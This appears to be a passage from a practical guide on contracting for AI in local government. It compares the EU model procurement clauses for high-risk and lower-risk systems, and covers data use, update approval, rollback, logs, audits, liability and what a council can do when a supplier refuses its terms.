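Buyers can start from two sets of model clauses that a group of public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published in March 2025. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the clauses are neither binding nor officially endorsed by the Commission. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) covers high-risk systems. A light version for lower-risk systems is available in Swedish as the European Commission's *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling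 av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025).

| Point | High-risk version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's data | The supplier may use it only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more (Article 15) | Same (Article 12) |
| Notice of changes | New documentation at least after every substantial modification (Article 4) | Same, but more changes can count as substantial |
| Approval of changes | The supplier repeats its own conformity assessment after a substantial modification (Article 11); the buyer has no veto | No conformity assessment and no veto |
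| Saved versions and rollback | No duty to keep or restore a version, only a means of stopping the system (Article 7) | Same |
| Logs | The supplier keeps those it controls until the contract ends, then hands them over; live access is optional (Article 5) | Same |
| Audit | Once a year, or in relation to a substantial modification (Article 20) | No audit, but the supplier must provide information that proves compliance (Article 9) |
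| Explaining decisions to residents | Optional duty to help the buyer (Article 14) | Standard duty (Article 11) |
| Reviewer staffing | No minimum time or number of staff | Same |
| Liability | Indemnities for intellectual property, data protection and similar claims (Article 18) | Same (Article 15) |
| Exit | The supplier returns the buyer's data in a common format (Article 17), but need not hand over the model | Same (Article 14) |

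Helping to explain decisions is standard in the light version but optional in the high-risk one, which seems odd. The reason may be that the AI Act itself gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. Until that right applies, a buyer using the high-risk version should include the option.

### Training on the buyer's data and corrections

Both versions cover data that the parties create or collect under the contract, including labels. The officers' findings should therefore count as the council's data once the supplier uses them to develop the system. But the supplier may use them for "the performance of the Agreement", and it could argue that this includes retraining the council's own model. It would have a weaker case for improving a product that it sells to others, but if ten councils share one model, retraining it for one council also changes the product for the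 other nine.

The council should therefore state separately in the data annex whether the supplier may use corrections to find faults, to retrain the council's own model, and to train a model that other customers use. A council could reasonably allow the first use and refuse the third.

Both versions also let the buyer require the supplier to destroy the buyer's data. But deleting the officers' findings would not return the weight for a changed rent from 2.0 to 1.2. The Local Government Association warns of a developer training a model on people's personal data and keeping the model after the service has closed. If the council also wants the data's effect on the model removed, the contract has to require the supplier to delete the retrained version or restore one from before the training.

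The clauses are stronger on feedback loops. Article 3 of both versions requires the supplier to look for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. This duty covers any use of data that may affect the system during the contract, so it applies to a model that the supplier retrains every quarter. The AI Act's rule on systems that "continue to learn" may not cover such a model. The light version extends the duty to services that are not high-risk.

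### Notice, approval and rollback

Like the AI Act, the high-risk version does not count planned changes as substantial modifications. If the supplier described nightly retraining in its first conformity assessment, it would not have to repeat the assessment for each new version, and the buyer would have no right to an extra audit. The light version has no exception for planned changes, so a planned update that affects compliance is still a substantial modification.

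Either way, the supplier can release the update first and send the new documents afterwards. A buyer that wants a say before release needs its own definition of a notifiable change. The imaginary council's definition could cover any change the supplier makes to the model's parameters, the cut-off, the written instructions or the underlying model. The contract can then require test results and written approval before the change goes live, with the emergency route described earlier for urgent fixes. If the council doesn't reply in time, the old version should stay in place.

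Gowling WLG suggests a joint monitoring and change plan that sets out who reviews the results and how the supplier will release and check updates. The two sides can revise this plan as they learn more, but the buyer's right to refuse an update should be in the contract itself.

For rollback, the council can borrow from the AI clauses written by the Society for Computers and Law, a British association. These include an "off button" and a duty to return to an earlier, non-faulty version if the system malfunctions or the law requires it, according to Sanchez-Graells in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. The parties could still disagree about whether a version is faulty. To avoid this, the contract could let the council demand a rollback whenever accuracy on an agreed test set falls below a stated figure, and set a deadline for it, such as one working day.

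The supplier should keep every version of the model that has affected a resident until the time for complaints and appeals has passed. A supplier that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise this, but it can still promise to pass on, within two days, any notice that the model will be retired, and to let the council end the contract without penalty if the replacement fails its tests.

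### Logs, audits and reviewers' time

Both sets of clauses require logs with an "appropriate" level of traceability, and in particular a record of events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. A supplier might think a list of crashes and error messages is enough, so the council should name the six items in the decision trace and say which side records each. The supplier's software can record the model version, input, score, cut-off and reviewer automatically, but only the officer can supply her reason.

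The clauses make the supplier responsible only for logs "under its control". If the supplier rents a model that runs on another company's computers, some records may be outside its control, so it should copy the ones it needs as they are created.

The audit clause in the high-risk version lets the buyer interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises, set a deadline for fixing defects and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for any outside auditor, and also covers the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit reveals a breach. A yearly audit suits a model that changes four times a year better than one that changes every night. Auditors can't examine 365 versions, so for a model that changes nightly they should examine the limits and automatic tests that govern each release.

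Neither version sets a minimum time for review. The supplier can't hire the council's officers, but its updates can affect how long they have for each case. If an update raises the number of flagged cases from 400 a day to 600, the two reviewers in the earlier example will have 1.2 minutes for each case instead of 1.8. The contract can cap the number of flagged cases and require any excess to wait in a queue instead of taking effect unchecked. In return, the supplier may reasonably ask the council to commit to a set number of reviewers.

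### Liability and exit

Suppose the supplier releases an unapproved version that runs for two weeks and scores about 1,000 claims. The council reruns those claims on the approved version and finds 60 that only one of the versions selected. Officers have to examine those 60 again, correct some payments and apologise to residents.

The indemnities in the model clauses would not clearly cover this. They concern third-party claims about infringements of intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, whereas most of the council's loss is staff time. The contract could make the supplier pay for the rerun, the extra checks and any compensation whenever it releases a version without approval. If the supplier has deleted the old version, the council can't show which claims the update affected, so the contract should also make the supplier pay for checking all 1,000.

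The buyer must also indemnify the supplier against claims that the use of the buyer's data infringed someone's privacy. The wording does not limit this indemnity to uses that the buyer allowed, so a council should add that limit. Otherwise the council might have to pay for a claim that arose from the supplier training another product on residents' records.

Disputes can outlast the contract. If the council changes supplier in June, the claimant can still write in September about a decision made in March. The returned data and logs will show her score, but to explain it the council will need a copy of the version used in March, or the old supplier's promise to rerun claims for a fixed period. The Local Government Association advises councils to plan the shutdown before the tender, and to consider shorter terms or break clauses when a proposed use is new.

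### An empty shell?

Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar, thinks the model clauses do little to help buyers put these duties into practice. His main example is Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which he calls "an empty shell". It leaves the required accuracy to a blank annex and the security measures to a nearly blank one. He thinks the official commentary adds little. The clauses also contain drafting slips. For example, the definition of "intended purpose" refers to the annex on data, but the space for describing the purpose is in another annex.

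He also argued more broadly that, under the 2023 version, buyers who lack expertise will fill the gaps with industry standards or whatever the supplier proposes, and will become "rule-takers" in their own contracts. In his view, the few buyers skilled enough to write good annexes could have managed without the clauses. He therefore wants an independent authority to approve purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. He also warned that the light version could lead buyers to overlook protections found only in the other version. The 2025 light version fills one of the gaps he listed by including a duty to correct breaches, but it still lacks an audit right.

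His criticism is convincing for the two design choices. A buyer could sign the high-risk version with every annex blank and still have no accuracy target, no right to refuse an update and no idea how long reviewers will spend on each case. It is less convincing for data use, logs and audits, where the clauses create usable rights even with blank annexes. The Society for Computers and Law's version is similarly weak because many of its duties depend on "Good Industry Practice", which Sanchez-Graells says needs further explanation.

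A council can fill some of the gaps using its own tests. The annex on accuracy could require every new version of the letter-sorting service to file correctly at least 93% of an agreed set of 1,060 verified letters. The annex on oversight could require the software to hold each flagged claim until an officer has entered a reason. Neither term needs a technical standard, but someone at the council has to verify the letters.

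The full set of clauses isn't always worth the effort. In a guide for company lawyers on these clauses, the Oregon State Bar says even the light version may be excessive for some systems, such as one that drafts marketing material for staff who check it and take responsibility for it.

### When the supplier refuses

A small council may know which contract terms it wants and still fail to get them. For *Spending wisely*, Machirori and Studman (2024) interviewed people involved in buying AI for English local government, including council staff, suppliers and regulators. They found that suppliers usually knew much more about the technology than buyers did, and that a few large suppliers held too much power. Some procurement teams bought AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and keep up with others, and that pressure makes a bad contract harder to refuse.

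Suppliers will more readily agree to record a version number in each log entry and give notice before a release, because both cost very little. A veto over updates is expensive for a company that runs one model for hundreds of customers. If the supplier refuses a veto, the council could ask for 60 days' notice, a chance to test the new version and the right to leave with a refund if the tests fail. The council could not block the update, but it could still decide whether to expose its residents to it.

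Councils can also negotiate together. Ten councils that would each pay £40,000 a year can offer a supplier £400,000, and each would need to verify only 106 of the 1,060 letters in a shared test set. But they must agree on one set of terms and may end up depending on one supplier. Machirori and Studman call for a national taskforce that would, among other things, write contract templates to strengthen councils' bargaining position. The templates would help councils that have no time to organise a joint purchase, provided they don't leave the difficult parts blank.

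Without the supplier's agreement, the council can save each input and output in its own system, record its officers' reasons and ask a chatbot the same 100 questions every week. The records will preserve most of the decision trace, though not the model itself, and the repeated questions will reveal many changes that the supplier doesn't announce.

A council can also buy the service for a narrower purpose. If a chatbot supplier won't give notice of changes, the council could let the chatbot answer questions about library opening hours and have staff answer questions about benefits. A resident given a wrong answer by the chatbot would then waste a trip rather than lose a month's rent. The restriction has to be built into the software as well as written into the contract, because residents will ask the chatbot about benefits anyway.

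If none of this reduces the risk enough, the council can decide not to buy, which the Local Government Association calls a "legitimate outcome" of a council's assessments. Deciding against a purchase is easiest before the award, while the old process still works and the staff who run it are still there. The council could also have experienced staff choose fixed indicators, as the Dutch benefits office did in its 2021 pilot, which would need no retraining clause.
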